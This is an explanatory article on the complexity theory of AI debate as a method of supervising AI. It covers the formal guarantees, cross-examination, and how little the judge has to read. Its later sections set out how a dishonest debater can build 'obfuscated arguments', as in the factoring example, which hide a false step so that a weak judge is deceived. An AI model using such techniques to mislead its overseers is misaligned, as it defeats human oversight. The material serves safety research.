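# Computational limits of AI debate: unlimited debaters and arguments written out in full

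## How a debate is modelled as a computation, and whose effort is counted

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a much weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, both systems see a question, each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case.

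The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Theorists have since tried to work out when the claim is true, and have found that it depends heavily on how much computation each party can do.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through a code review that makes a good running example. An AI system, Alice, submits a large pull request (a package of proposed changes to a codebase). A human expert could read all of it, but too slowly to supply the many verdicts that training needs, so a second system, Bob, reviews it. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. Bob picks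 out one step of her trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as she describes. Alice appeals to the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production environment runs a version that differs from that documentation. The judge now only has to check which version production runs.

The judge never understands the pull request, but can still assess it from a single narrow fact because Bob chose that fact. If the code had a flaw, he would have steered the dispute towards it. This only works if Bob can find the flaw. Finding a bug can take far more work than writing it did, which is why effort matters so much in the mathematics of debate.

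### Problems, time and memory

To prove anything about the game, theorists model the participants as algorithms and ask which questions the game can settle. They use the vocabulary of computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

A *decision problem* is a question with a yes-or-no answer for every input. "Does this pull request meet its specification?" is a decision problem whose input is the pull request and the specification. Formally, the problem is the set L of inputs whose correct answer is yes, and Alice claims that a given input x belongs to L. Considering only yes-or-no questions loses little generality, because standard techniques turn the search for a longer answer into a series of such questions.

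An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, on an input of length n, its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while an exponential count such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps for any computer to finish. Theorists treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible", but it is a rough one because n²⁰ is also polynomial.

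Three classes of problem come up often. P contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every yes answer has a proof, or *witness*, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the witness takes much longer. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps.

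Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. A judge working unaided can solve problems in P, a judge checking answers proposed by a single AI can solve problems in NP, and a judge watching a debate between perfect players can solve any problem in PSPACE. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Human judgement as a black box

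In the 2018 model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that includes the human. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement separately, as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. An algorithm can use the answers but cannot see how the oracle produces them. An oracle suits human judgement because nobody can write down the code for it. It can also represent other outside information, such as a search result or a sensor reading. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the 2023 paper also covers an oracle that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability.

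*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, gives an example of a task that mixes such questions with mechanical work. A researcher wants a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified analysis. An ordinary program could do much of this, but a person must judge whether a flaw is "clear", so each such decision is a question to the human-judgement oracle.

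The *transcript* of a computation is its step-by-step record. A computation of T steps has a transcript of T entries, where entry t is what the machine wrote at step t and the last entry is the output. For a language model following instructions, the transcript is the text it produces as it works. This field relies mainly on two facts about transcripts. First, if the final output is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. Second, each step depends on only a little of what came before (a few earlier entries for an ordinary step, the text of the question for an oracle step), so anyone can check a single step without reading the rest.

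A *human-checkable argument* is a transcript of length T in which every step either follows plain instructions or answers a question that a human could answer. When the task is to find a solution as well as verify it, Alice first states the solution, such as a plan for the meta-analysis, and the transcript records the check that it is good.

The model counts a question to the oracle as one step, whether a person needs a second or a week to answer it, and treats the answer as correct by definition. Irving addressed the assumption of correctness in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where he described debate as a faster way to evaluate an enormous computation, one that could in principle follow every branch of an argument and consult humans at the end of each. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would give a good result and, separately,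 on whether debate reproduces that result. Theorems about debate address the second condition, but systematic human bias can make the first fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists good human input as a separate assumption from those the debate protocol needs.

### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol is a set of rules for who speaks when and how the judge decides. It should have both *completeness*, meaning that an honest Alice wins if the claim is true, and *soundness*, meaning that an honest Bob wins if the claim is false. In the code review, completeness means that the judge accepts working code however much Bob quibbles, and soundness means that the judge rejects broken code however cleverly Alice defends it. Neither property is enough alone. For example, a judge who rejects everything satisfies soundness but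 also rejects working code.

The 2023 definition uses two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If x is in L, the judge accepts with probability at least c when Alice is honest, whatever Bob does. If x is not in L, the judge accepts with probability at most s when Bob is honest, whatever Alice does. When nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise a fixed gap between them is enough, because the debate can be repeated and the majority verdict taken. If the honest side wins each run with probability two thirds, the majority of 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand.

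This definition is demanding because the honest strategy must be fixed first and then work against every possible opponent.

### Four costs

What the definition leaves open is how much the winning takes. There are four quantities to track:

- the honest debater's time, meaning the steps that the side arguing for the truth needs in order to win (Alice if the claim is true, Bob if it is false);
- the dishonest debater's time, meaning the steps available to the side arguing for the falsehood;
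- the judge's time;
- the number of human judgements, meaning the questions that the judge puts to the oracle.

The honest and dishonest debaters' computing power are counted separately because they affect the strength of a guarantee in opposite ways. A guarantee is stronger if it holds against a liar with unlimited time, but weaker if it requires the honest debater to have unlimited time, because some real system then has to supply that time. In training, the two debaters are typically the same model or closely related models, so they have the same computing budget. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that in earlier protocols an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than its dishonest opponent. The cause is the obfuscated argument, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) alignment team's research agenda describes as taking polynomial time to make and exponential time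 to refute.

The judge's two kinds of effort differ in cost because a computer can compare two strings or add up a column for almost nothing, while getting an answer from a person is slow and expensive.

The debaters also query the oracle, but their queries don't count as human judgements. A query by Alice represents a model predicting what a person would answer, using knowledge from pre-training or earlier debates. Only the judge's queries take human time, because a human rater answers them. This way of counting is fair, but the formal model overstates the debaters' accuracy. They query the same oracle as the judge, so their predictions are always right, while a real model's will sometimes be wrong.

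Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras summarise a protocol by three of the four numbers: debater time, judge time and oracle queries. They leave out the dishonest debater's time because their definitions of completeness and soundness already allow the opponent unlimited time. They call a debate *doubly-efficient* when the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the input and of a single query, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than the input, ideally not at all. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) counts the same quantities. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also counts the bits of the debate that the judge has to read, on the ground that human time is among the most expensive resources.

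### The two assumptions

In the 2018 model, Irving and colleagues gave both debaters arbitrary computational power, so that "the only limitation is the supervision signal". This assumption is harmless, even welcome, for the dishonest debater, but it is an enormous concession to the honest one, who may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the question to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption too strong in their 2026 paper. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch a structured argument that a debate-trained system would be safe, consider it unclear whether debate works once debaters have limits. They require of any usable protocol that honesty remain the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing budgets. The UK AISI post on the same sketch describes the assumption of unbounded debaters as "of course unrealistic".

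The 2023 model still gives the dishonest debater unlimited computation but limits the honest debater, who can win in at most T log T steps, up to a constant factor, where T is the length of the human-checkable argument. This assumes that an AI can do about T steps of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say a key limitation is that the AI models must be able to produce reasoning, possibly at great length, that careful human analysis could have verified. In the pull request example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection from Bob in advance.

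UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* groups the 2023 paper with work that models limited reasoners by limiting their computation, whereas standard equilibrium analysis assumes unbounded players. However, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, covers the 2018 and 2023 protocols along with two others and rates all of them "insufficient in at least some way".

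| | Honest debater's time | Dishonest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human checks the full argument alone | no debate | no debate | about T | up to T |
| 2018 model, Irving and colleagues | unlimited | unlimited | polynomial in n | no separate count |
| 2023 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | about T | unlimited | far below T | a constant number |

In the 2023 result, T describes the debater's effort, not the human's. Suppose the full argument for the caffeine meta-analysis runs to a million steps. A person checking it without a debate might have to answer up to a million questions, because any step could be a matter of judgement and could be wrong. In the simplest version of the debate, Alice writes out the million steps, Bob points to one he disputes, and the judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question. If the argument were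 a thousand times longer, Alice's work would grow a little more than a thousandfold, but the judge would still need to ask at most one question.

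## Debaters with unlimited computing power

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved the first mathematical guarantee for debate. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer after a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play optimally. A debater plays optimally by always making the statement that does best against the best possible replies. PSPACE is a large class that includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as its state can always be described briefly, and working out who wins from a Go position when the rules cap the number of moves.

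The theorem assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem. For Go, the judge is a program that applies the rules and counts the score. Nobody can choose how a person reasons, so the theorem shows what debate can do with a suitable judge, but not whether people are suitable.

### Adding one message at a time

The judge, H, is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and outputs yes or no. With no debate, the judge computes H(q), where q is the question, and can solve the problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a system learns from answers that people can produce themselves.

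Now suppose Alice sends one message, x, and the judge computes H(q, x). The answer to q is yes exactly when some x makes the judge say yes, written ∃x H(q, x). This is the definition of NP, with x as the witness. For example, if q is whether a large number has a factor below a million, Alice names the factor and the judge does the division. The counterpart in machine learning is reinforcement learning, where people rate outputs that they could not have produced.

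One message can show that something exists, but it often can't show that nothing better exists. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether a better place exists without going through the whole list. With a second message, Bob can name a better place if there is one, so Alice can win only by naming the best destination. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is a destination x such that, for every rival y, the judge sides with x. Two messages are enough however long the list is, since Bob does the searching. Theorists call the class of problems with formulas of this shape Σ₂P, and believe it is larger than NP.

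The judge may not be able to compare destinations directly. In Irving and colleagues' version of the example, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each extra message adds a quantifier to the formula, alternating between "there is" for Alice and "for every" for Bob. A fixed number n of messages gives the class ΣₙP, level n of the *polynomial hierarchy*. If the number of messages can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

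The full reason for an answer is the tree of all possible exchanges. With two options at each of 100 turns, the tree has about 10³⁰ branches, and the judge sees one of them. That branch is good evidence about the rest only if the debaters stick to their claims. If Alice claims that Alaska is best and then responds to the suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose even if Hawaii is a good choice, because she has abandoned her claim.

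### The proof in both directions

Irving and colleagues write their result as DEBATE = PSPACE. One half of the equation is that debate can solve only problems in PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain why in a footnote to *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI: a backtracking search can solve any such game with about as much memory as the transcript takes up. The search follows one line of statements to the end, notes the judge's verdict, then goes back one statement, tries the alternative, and so on. A position where Alice speaks is winning for her if at least one continuation is, and a position where Bob speaks is winning for her only if every continuation is. The search can take exponentially long, but it only has to store the current line and a few notes about each turn.

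The other half is that debate reaches every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues take this from a textbook theorem, which turns any such problem into a formula with alternating quantifiers. *Debate is efficient with your time* sketches a proof that is itself a debate:

1. Take an algorithm that uses s bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program. It has at most 2ˢ possible states, so if it halts at all, it does so within 2ˢ steps. Otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever.
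2. Alice claims that the algorithm gets from its starting state to "yes" within 2ˢ steps, and writes down its state at the halfway point.
3. If her claim is false, at least one half is false too. Either the algorithm does not get from the start to her halfway state in the time allowed, or it does not get from there to "yes". Bob picks a false half.
4. Alice writes down the state halfway through that half, and the process repeats. After s rounds, the dispute is about a single step, which the judge checks.

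If Alice's original claim is true, she reports the true states and Bob never has a false half to pick. An algorithm with 1,000 bits of memory could run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) steps, but the debate about it takes only 1,000 rounds.

This method needs a computation with no randomness. In a simulation where every step involves chance, Alice could choose the chance outcomes so that each step looks plausible on its own but the final result is very improbable. Bob would have no false step to point to. One fix is to make the random numbers part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They left finding a more natural protocol as an open problem.

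The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied a type of imaginary computer whose computation splits into branches. At some branch points, which correspond to Alice's turns, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts. At the others, which correspond to Bob's turns, it accepts only if all branches do. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves with polynomial memory (PSPACE), and pointed out the connection to winning strategies in games. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits this line of work with the debate version of the theorem, which states that two unbounded debaters and a polynomial-time judge decide exactly PSPACE. In 2018, Irving and colleagues added the idea of using the game to train AI systems.

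### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues use the question of how many prime numbers lie below x to show how the debate narrows down a dispute. The judge can quickly test whether a given number is prime, but for large x there are far too many numbers to test.

Alice states the number of primes below x and the number below x/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks such a half. Alice then splits that range in two, and they continue until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

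Barnes and colleagues use a version small enough to follow by hand. Alice says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are really eight. Suppose she says that five of them are no greater than 10 and four are from 11 to 20. The second count is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so Bob disputes the first. She then says that three are no greater than 5, which is also correct, and that two are from 6 to 10. Bob disputes the count from 6 to 10. She says that one of those two is from 6 to 8 and the other is 9 or 10. Bob disputes the prime at 9 or 10, so Alice has to say which number it is, and she picks 9. The judge divides 9 by 3 and finds that it isn't prime. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different range, but her counts have to add up to nine, so at least one of them would still have been too high.

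For x near 10³⁰, which is about 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge does about 100 subtractions and one primality test. The debaters would need about 10³⁰ tests to check every number, and even the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about √x steps, or 10¹⁵. A large computer could manage that, but if x has 1,000 binary digits, the same method needs about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, while the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds.

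An honest Alice must know the exact count below x and at every midpoint that Bob might lead her to. When Alice is lying, Bob must know the exact count in at least one of the two halves in each round. A good approximation is not enough, because Alice's total may be wrong by only one. If Bob ever picks a half that she has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If only one half is wrong each time and Bob has to guess which, his chance of following the error through 100 rounds is one in 2¹⁰⁰. Obfuscated arguments exploit this weakness in debaters with limited computing power.

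### Questioning copies of a debater

In the halving debate, Alice has to write out the full state of the computation at each midpoint. If the state is too long for the judge to read, she can only describe it, and a vague description lets her cheat. Barnes and colleagues saw this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. In one, a debater argued that water would spill over because "the displacement of the iceberg" increased as air escaped from inside it. The displacement of the ice alone did increase, but that did not make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would have made it spill, but there was no such increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged.

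Their remedy is *cross-examination*. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which cannot see anything that has happened since and so does not know where he will attack. He can quote the copy's answers to the judge. In the iceberg debate, he would ask copies of Alice what "the iceberg" includes. If they consistently say the ice alone, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they say the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction.

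The same method lets a debate cover a text too long to send to the judge, such as the full record of a computation that takes exponential time and memory. Bob can ask one copy of Alice for one bit of the machine's state at some step, and ask another copy for a different bit. No copy knows what the others have been asked, so their answers behave like a fixed text that Alice cannot revise after seeing where Bob looks. If copies disagree about a bit, Bob treats the more common answer as her commitment. He finds a step that breaks the machine's rules, and the judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice then changes one of those bits in the main debate, Bob questions several copies to show that she has changed her answer.

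According to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, contains the problems where every yes answer has a witness that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The witness may be exponentially long. Alice chooses a witness and a complete record of a computation that checks it, and her copies answer questions about both. If the true answer is no, no valid witness exists, so every such record contains a wrong step.

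Cross-examination requires Bob to predict what Alice's copies will say, which takes more than computing power. Barnes and colleagues justify this requirement by treating the two debaters as copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. But this creates a problem for training, because a dishonest Alice wants to be consistent with her own copies and unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether cross-examination can be combined with prover-estimator debate, a later protocol for debaters with limited computing power.

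Complexity theorists had already found that hiding information from the debaters makes debate more powerful. In a *refereed game*, the judge exchanges private messages with each of two unbounded debaters. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) summarises Feige and Kilian's 1997 results on these games. With one round of private questions and answers, refereed games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which seem to need many rounds in an open debate. With polynomially many rounds, they can decide exactly those in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP. Each debater in a refereed game remembers its private conversation and can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, whereas a cross-examined copy has no such memory, which holds Alice to a fixed text.

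### How little the judge has to read

So far the judge has read the whole debate and then run a polynomial-time computation on it. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge can avoid nearly all of this work by having the debaters argue about the judge's computation too. That computation can be written as a circuit of m logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. After the original debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output goes against her. To check Bob's claim about a gate, the judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs.

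The total is log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in the input length n. The paper's main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may also use an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length.

A counting argument proves the converse, that debate cannot go beyond PSPACE/poly when the judge reads so few bits. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than nᵃ positions that could ever be read. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table telling the judge where to look next then fits within the polynomial-length advice that PSPACE/poly allows.

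A counting argument also gives a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. A judge who flips coins and may be wrong a third of the time can save at most three bits. Raising the lower limit even slightly would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because a proof that some problem in P requires log₂ n + 6 bits would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such bound known when the paper appeared in February 2026 was about 5n.

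The paper says the judge needs to read around 20 bits for any problem with a million-bit input. This figure is generally too low, because 20 is only log₂ of a million. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, the protocol takes 43 bits, and with n³ gates it takes 63, which is still very few. A bigger obstacle is that Alice can only write out the judge's gates if everyone knows the circuit, and nobody has a circuit for a human judge. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge is opaque, when the judge consults human values, and when the debaters have limited computing power.

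As Drucker recounts, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed in the 1990s that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, however long the input. This does not contradict the lower limit of log₂ n, because they count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the input. Their judge also flips O(log n) coins to decide where to look, whereas the 2026 judge uses about the same number of bits reading where Bob points. The coin flips make the check less reliable. A true claim always passes if Alice plays well, but a false one fails only with some fixed probability, so the judge has to repeat the check to be confident.

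Random spot checks work only if errors are widespread. In the construction that Drucker describes, the debaters write in a redundant code, which lets Bob keep the transcript far from anything the judge should accept when Alice's claim is false. Alice then adds a specially formatted proof that the transcript is acceptable, and a few random probes have a fair chance of exposing a false claim. Drucker's own contribution was to shorten such debates to nearly the size of the original judge's circuit. The 2026 approach looks more natural for human supervision, because a person could make little sense of a few scattered encoded bits but can often judge a particular step that an opponent has singled out.

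### What unlimited power supplies

All these protocols rely on Bob to find the flaw. If Alice's claim is false, there must be a false half, a wrong gate or a broken step somewhere, but Bob may have to find that one bad entry among exponentially many. The theorems assume that he always succeeds, and the judge depends on this because the judge accepts as true any claim that Bob leaves unchallenged.

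The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects to that last step. To reach PSPACE, the judge has to accept claims about enormous computations until someone refutes them. The essay describes this as strange behaviour for a human judge, since it amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. A judge who instead weighs each claim on its merits reaches only NP, and further rounds of debate then help expose dishonesty but don't extend debate to harder problems. According to a reply under the essay, debate spares the human from working out how to break a question into checkable parts, but the debaters have to be strong enough to find the entire breakdown themselves.

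Optimal play is as hard as the problems that debate is supposed to solve. In Drucker's simple example, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, one trying to satisfy every clause and the other trying to prevent it. Deciding who wins is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is in PSPACE and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. So a polynomial-time debater that played every debate optimally could exist only if P = PSPACE.

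Theorists expect that P and PSPACE are different, but as of December 2026 the question appears to be open. A proof that they are equal would also show that P = NP, because NP lies between them, and *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved on November 28. On November 24, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long seen as a warm-up for it. P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker statement than P ≠ NP, so it could be proved before P versus NP is settled, but no such proof seems to have appeared.

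Irving and colleagues offered the complexity classes only as an analogy. They used it to argue that a weak judge need not limit what an AI system can learn to do, so the limits would come from the system's capacity and our ability to train it. They also noted that the theory assumes judges are limited but make no errors. Since no practical system can play optimally, they said, the behavior of nearly optimal debaters is what matters. They hoped such debaters would still try to be honest and would sometimes miss arguments without intending to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

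## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally capable but, unlike the debaters in the 2018 theorem, have limited computing power. If Alice's claim is false, her argument for it still contains an error, and Bob may even be able to prove that it does. But he can win only by pointing to the error, and he may have no feasible way to find it. Such an argument is called an *obfuscated argument*. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so Bob gains nothing by cross-examining her.

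Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) added that people debating in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose, in ways that look much like honest argument.

### Debates about physics puzzles

The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019. People who understood a question well stood in for advanced AI systems, and a judge who did not understand it tried to pick the right answer. The debaters were researchers, outside collaborators and paid contractors. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a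 wrong one by any means available. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers judged the debates. The results were poor, and stayed unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

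The researchers then spent about a year changing the rules. They made each debater set out a few short claims and confined the next round to a single disputed claim, so that nobody could change the subject. When debaters resorted to vague wording, the researchers added cross-examination. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were individually true but misleading together, so the researchers added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported. Others kept steering the debate back to the same question, so debaters had to give up part of their score to choose the next topic. The researchers also screened the judges, accepting only people who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

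Debates about probabilities needed a separate rule. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Compared with an honest opponent who says 98%, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points in 98 cases out of 100 and loses about 5.3 in the other two, for an average loss of nearly 0.09.

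None of these rules helped when the honest debater could not locate the error. Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one of the pipes, and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was wrong. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other.

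By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They gave examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument branches into many subquestions, and at the early branches it is hard to tell which half contains the mistake.

### How to build one

The method starts from an answer that Alice has to defend, whether or not it is true. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about even odds of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. She defends each of those two claims in the same way, and so on.

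A version in formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. In logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Let F be the false claim that Alice is defending, and let A be some statement that neither debater can settle. Alice asserts:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend either of them (call it X), Alice picks another unsettled statement, Y, and asserts "if Y, then X" and "if (if Y, then X), then X". Together these imply X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Y. So each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one error among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if every unsettled statement was equally likely to be true or false, each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Bob has less than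 a 0.1% chance of picking it. A judge who checked 100 claims at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

Bob can only say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 steps. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If the judge trusts long arguments until someone finds an error, false claims get through and debate loses soundness. If the judge rejects them whenever Bob says an error is likely, Alice can no longer win with a long, true argument, and debate loses completeness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for the steps instead of having to find the false one.

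### Claiming that a composite number is prime

The clearest example uses factoring, because mathematicians have studied its difficulty for so long. Let x = pq, where p and q are large primes that neither debater knows. Both debaters can quickly show that x is composite (not prime) without finding p or q. If x were an odd prime, 2ˣ⁻¹ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by x, so any other remainder proves that x is composite. For x = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is proved composite without using its factors, 3 and 5. For a 300-digit number, the calculation takes about a thousand squarings.

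Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She splits the range from 2 to x − 1 into 1,000 intervals and claims separately that each one contains no factor of x. The only factors in the range are p and q, so at most two of her claims are false, and if Bob challenges one at random, he picks a false one at most 0.2% of the time. Alice then splits the challenged interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests by division. For x near 10³⁰⁰, this takes about 100 rounds, and Bob's chance of reaching p or q by choosing at random is about 2 in 10³⁰⁰.

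Bob can do better than guess at random if the intervals are equal, because the smaller factor cannot be greater than √x, or 10¹⁵⁰, and so must be in the first interval. Alice prevents this by dividing up only the numbers up to √x, which is enough to establish her claim, and by placing the boundaries so that the factor is equally likely to be in any interval. Barnes and Christiano's version has only two intervals, but Alice chooses the dividing point in the same way. Even if both debaters know that p has 150 digits, Bob's chance is still only about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

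Bob can win reliably only if he can factor x. Anyone could play Alice's part against him by writing down boundaries and claiming each time that there is no factor. If Bob always chose the right interval, his choices would lead to p within about 50 rounds, so a reliable strategy for Bob would give a factoring algorithm. Alice only needs to write out about 50,000 boundaries.

This works only if x is too large for Bob to factor, and that limit rose in 2026. In September, Weis published the two prime factors of a 270-digit (896-bit) number in *RSA-896* (2026), having found them with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that this took about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years) and that a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work. A number near 10³⁰⁰ has 997 bits, so Bob could probably factor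 it and win if he had a large data centre. RSA-2048, the 617-digit challenge number in Barnes and Christiano's example, is a safer choice. The website roughly extrapolates that factoring it would take 10¹² GPU-years, or 35 billion times the work for RSA-896.

That extrapolation assumes the best published method. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the public cannot tell whether the weaknesses make factoring easier. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as advising people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA, a form of encryption that relies on factoring being hard. If a fast factoring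 method exists, Bob can win this debate at any practical size.

The problem would remain, because factoring is only one instance of a general pattern that Barnes and colleagues had described. The question is whether any string of n bits has a given property. Bob can prove that such a string exists but can't produce it, and Alice denies that it exists by dividing the possible strings into cases. Hash functions, which turn inputs of any length into short outputs, provide another example. SHA-256 has 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so at least two of those inputs must share an output, but finding such a pair appears to be infeasible. If Alice says that no such pair exists, Bob can refute her by counting, but he can't find the pair he would need to win a debate about cases.

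### What this does to the 2018 theorem

The theorem still holds in the factoring debate. Honest Bob has a perfect strategy, which is to factor x and then always challenge the interval containing p. The theorem guarantees that this strategy exists but doesn't limit how much computation it takes. If the only way to find an n-bit string with the required property is to try them all, Bob needs up to 2ⁿ steps, while Alice can deny that such a string exists by splitting the cases in two about n times. (Factoring is less extreme, since the best published methods take more than polynomial but less than exponential time.) If both debaters had the same amount of computation, Alice would usually win, and training would reward her for lying.

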